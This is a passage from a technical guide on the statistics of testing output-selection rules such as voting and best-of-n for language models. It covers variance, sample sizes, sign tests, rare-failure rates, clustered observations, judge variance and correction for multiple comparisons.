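The vote scored highest even though it needed less computation than every other rule except the random pick. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the vote's 2.5-point lead over the tournament amounts to less than one problem.

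### Preference, spread and extremes

A single figure can't show whether a rule meets the user's goal. A test should report three results separately: how much users like the chosen outputs on average, how much the outputs for one prompt vary, and how often an output is far off.

To measure the spread, the tester can divide a pool of 20 draws into four separate groups of five and apply each rule to each group. The variance among the four outputs a rule chooses shows how repeatable that rule is. Overlapping groups would make the variance look too small, because the same draw would often be chosen several times. The tester has to calculate the variance separately for each prompt, since ratings also differ between easy and hard requests.

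One output per prompt is too few to compare rules fairly, because variation between outputs can easily look like a difference between rules. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between repeated outputs for the same prompt made up 10.6% to 33.7% of the total variance.

The tester should decide what counts as an extreme output before seeing any results. It could be an estimate more than double or less than half the true figure, or a draft the user would have to throw away. Win rates don't capture these cases well, as the earlier example of the deleted database showed.

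### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose that users choose between the outputs of two rules, and one rule truly wins 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the gap between 55% and an even split.

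| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

These figures exclude ties. If the two rules return the same draw one time in five, 780 real comparisons require about 980 prompts.

For scores such as accuracy, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for the number of questions:

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

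Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the two methods varies from question to question. The other terms are the random variance of each method's score on one question, divided by K, the number of times the tester runs that method on the question. If repeated runs always give the same score and ω² is 1/9, detecting a gap of three points requires 969 questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each method ten times per question instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

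The formula assumes that the tester compares the two methods question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the tester runs two models once each and compares only their overall averages, the gap has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

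Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it changes the behaviour under study. In a test of selection rules, it would also make the candidates more alike.

### Small leads and rare failures

Agent benchmarks often have fewer than 100 tasks, so a lead of a few tasks may be due to chance. A sign test ignores the tasks that both methods solved or both failed, and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly. A net gain of six tasks is therefore stronger evidence when the methods differed on fewer tasks.

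| Tasks only method A solved | Tasks only method B solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.39 |

The verifier that checked delivered results on Terminal-Bench had a lead of this size, 80 tasks to 74. Readers can't work out the split from the totals, so testers should publish results for each task.

Measuring how often a rule produces rare extreme outputs takes a much larger test. If a rule produces none in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 5%. So 100 trials without an extreme output are compatible with a rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such trials. For example, taking the median of five outputs reduces a 10% fault rate to 0.86%, and 100 such medians would include no faults 42% of the time.

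Showing that one rule produces fewer extremes than another takes even more outputs. A test needs about 2,300 outputs from each rule to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate. Few developers could ask users to read that many. An automatic check could flag suspicious outputs for people to review, as long as they also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many extremes the check misses.

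### Users and prompts as clusters

All these numbers assume independent observations. Ten judgements by the same user are not independent, because that user may always prefer short answers. The effective number of observations is therefore smaller, and the earlier formula for correlated draws gives its size. If 78 users each make ten comparisons and the correlation within a user is 0.1, the 780 comparisons are equivalent to about 410 independent ones. The test would then need about 148 users instead of 78. Recruiting more people helps more than asking each person for more judgements.

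Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which ignores such groups. A simple remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. If several users judge the same prompts, the tester has to allow for grouping by both user and prompt.

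More prompts can't remove uncertainty about the judge either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that variance from the choice of judge and its instructions stays the same however many items a test has. A test of best-of-n with one judge therefore shows only how well best-of-n works with that judge. To draw a conclusion about best-of-n in general, the tester has to repeat the comparison with several judges and several wordings of the instructions.

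Testing many rules also produces false winners. Six rules make 15 pairs, and if none of the rules differed, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction for this problem, which requires the smallest of the 15 p-values to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, the next below 0.05/14, and so on. A 6-to-0 split, with a p-value of 0.03, would no longer be significant. Testers can avoid much of this penalty by naming one main comparison before collecting data.
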